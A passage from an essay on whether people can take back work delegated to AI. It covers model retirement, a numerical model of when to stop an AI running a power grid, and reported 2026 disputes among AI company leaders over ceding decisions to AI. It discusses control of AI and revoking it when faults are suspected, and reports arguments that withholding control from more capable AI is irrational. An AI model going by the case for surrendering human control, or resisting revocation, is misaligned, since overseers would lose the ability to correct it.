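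But keeping the weights does not keep the model in service. Anthropic says the cost of offering old models rises roughly in line with their number, so it continues to retire them. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users and, on request, to developers. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company has not committed to doing this for every model. *Model deprecations* promises that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, will stay in service for at least a year. A customer who chose it as a fallback would therefore have to check regularly that it was still available.

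Anthropic made the pledge for safety, research, users attached to a model, and possibly the models themselves. It did not present the pledge as a backup for customers. An older model from the same company is also a poor fallback when the problem is with the company or with something all its models share.

A working fallback also makes the customer's threat to leave credible. The AI delegate's supplier then has the same reasons to respond as a chief executive who can be dismissed, and will probably fix faults sooner if it knows the customer could switch within a week. It is far from clear that the delegate itself would behave better because its users could dismiss it.

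### A delegate far abler than any substitute

So far we have assumed that the fallback can roughly do the delegate's urgent work. Suppose instead that the delegate is much better at it than any person or other system. The dismissal rule from the company example then seems always to favor keeping the delegate, because a successor worth far less than the incumbent is never worth appointing, however easy the changeover. On this argument, revoking the delegate's authority always sacrifices too much, and money spent on a fallback would do more good if the delegate spent it.

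Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports a related argument that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing disease or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Proponents draw an analogy to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are safer.

A fallback need not perform as well as the AI delegate. It only has to keep things tolerable while people find out what is wrong. They would consider revoking the delegate's authority when they suspected it of doing serious harm, so its usual performance is the wrong standard for the fallback.

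Take a hypothetical AI that runs a region's power supply. It is worth 100 a day to the region. A clumsy manual fallback would be worth 30, and having neither would cost 200 a day in blackouts. Stopping the AI therefore costs 300 a day without a fallback and 70 with one. If an investigation takes ten days, the totals are 3,000 and 700. Suppose that a serious fault would do 10,000 of harm if the AI kept running, and that stopping it would prevent this. It then makes sense to stop the AI whenever

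*chance of a serious fault × harm > cost of stopping*

Without a fallback, people should stop the AI only if they think a serious fault is more than 30% likely. Having a fallback lowers that threshold to 7%. The table shows the same calculation for more capable delegates.

| Value of the delegate a day | Suspicion that justifies a stop, without a fallback | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 7% |
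| 200 | 40% | 17% |
| 1,000 | No suspicion is enough | 97% |

The fallback saves 230 a day in every row, so it does not lose value as the delegate improves. But when the delegate is worth 1,000 a day, people with a fallback would still need to be almost certain of a fault before stopping it. The sceptics are right about that row if the possible harm stays at 10,000, but an AI that is ten times as useful may also be able to do ten times as much damage. If the possible harm is 100,000, the thresholds in the last row fall to 12% and just under 10%. Whether revocation remains worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether the harm a delegate could do grows as fast as its usefulness, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

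A low threshold also has a drawback, because people who stop the AI at a suspicion of 7% will be wrong about thirteen times in fourteen. After several false alarms, they may ignore the next alarm or stop maintaining the fallback.

The reply is weaker for a permanent dismissal. People may tolerate ten days of clumsy manual control, but not ten years. For a much more capable delegate, the fallback is therefore like an interim chief executive, giving people time to repair the delegate or find another of similar ability. They would need to restore the fallback before relying on the new delegate. Otherwise, they could be slow to remove a poor successor, as the boards in Langan's study were after an interim period.

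For some work, there may be no tolerable minimum level of service. If only an AI can respond fast enough to attacks by other AIs, a team of people can't serve as a fallback, and the only possible standby is a second AI of comparable ability with different faults. Such work could become more common as people build their lives around what a delegate can do and stop accepting the service they managed with ten years earlier. It is easiest to insist on a fallback before handing over the work, while people still do it.

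The calculation also assumes that people can judge how likely a fault is, which is harder when they do not understand the work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Someone in that position might keep a good fallback and never find a reason to use it. Practising the work may also help here, since staff who still decide some claims themselves are more likely to notice when the delegate's decisions look odd.

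### The dispute over ceding decisions

In late November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely cede authority to such systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

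Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks letting AI govern is "a terrible idea" but has mixed views about letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI with too little supervision, and a slower rollout where people need time to adapt to job losses.

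The distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible for deciding what to delegate, but it is less useful for judging whether people could take the work back. A country could leave every law and vote to people and still, without anyone deciding to cede authority, automate so many urgent tasks that no government would dare to stop the systems.

Mills cites two earlier remarks by Amodei that bear on this more directly. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Delay is most harmful in those cases, so a fallback matters most there and is also most dangerous to test. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse than an AI would. To do that, they would have to keep enough skill to decide tolerably well.

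Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. He competes with them, so he is not a neutral judge, but Castro also found that the companies differ less in practice than in what they say. A company could support its position with evidence by publishing how long its essential work would continue if it switched its models off. Anthropic would have to start with its software. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up the development of its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).
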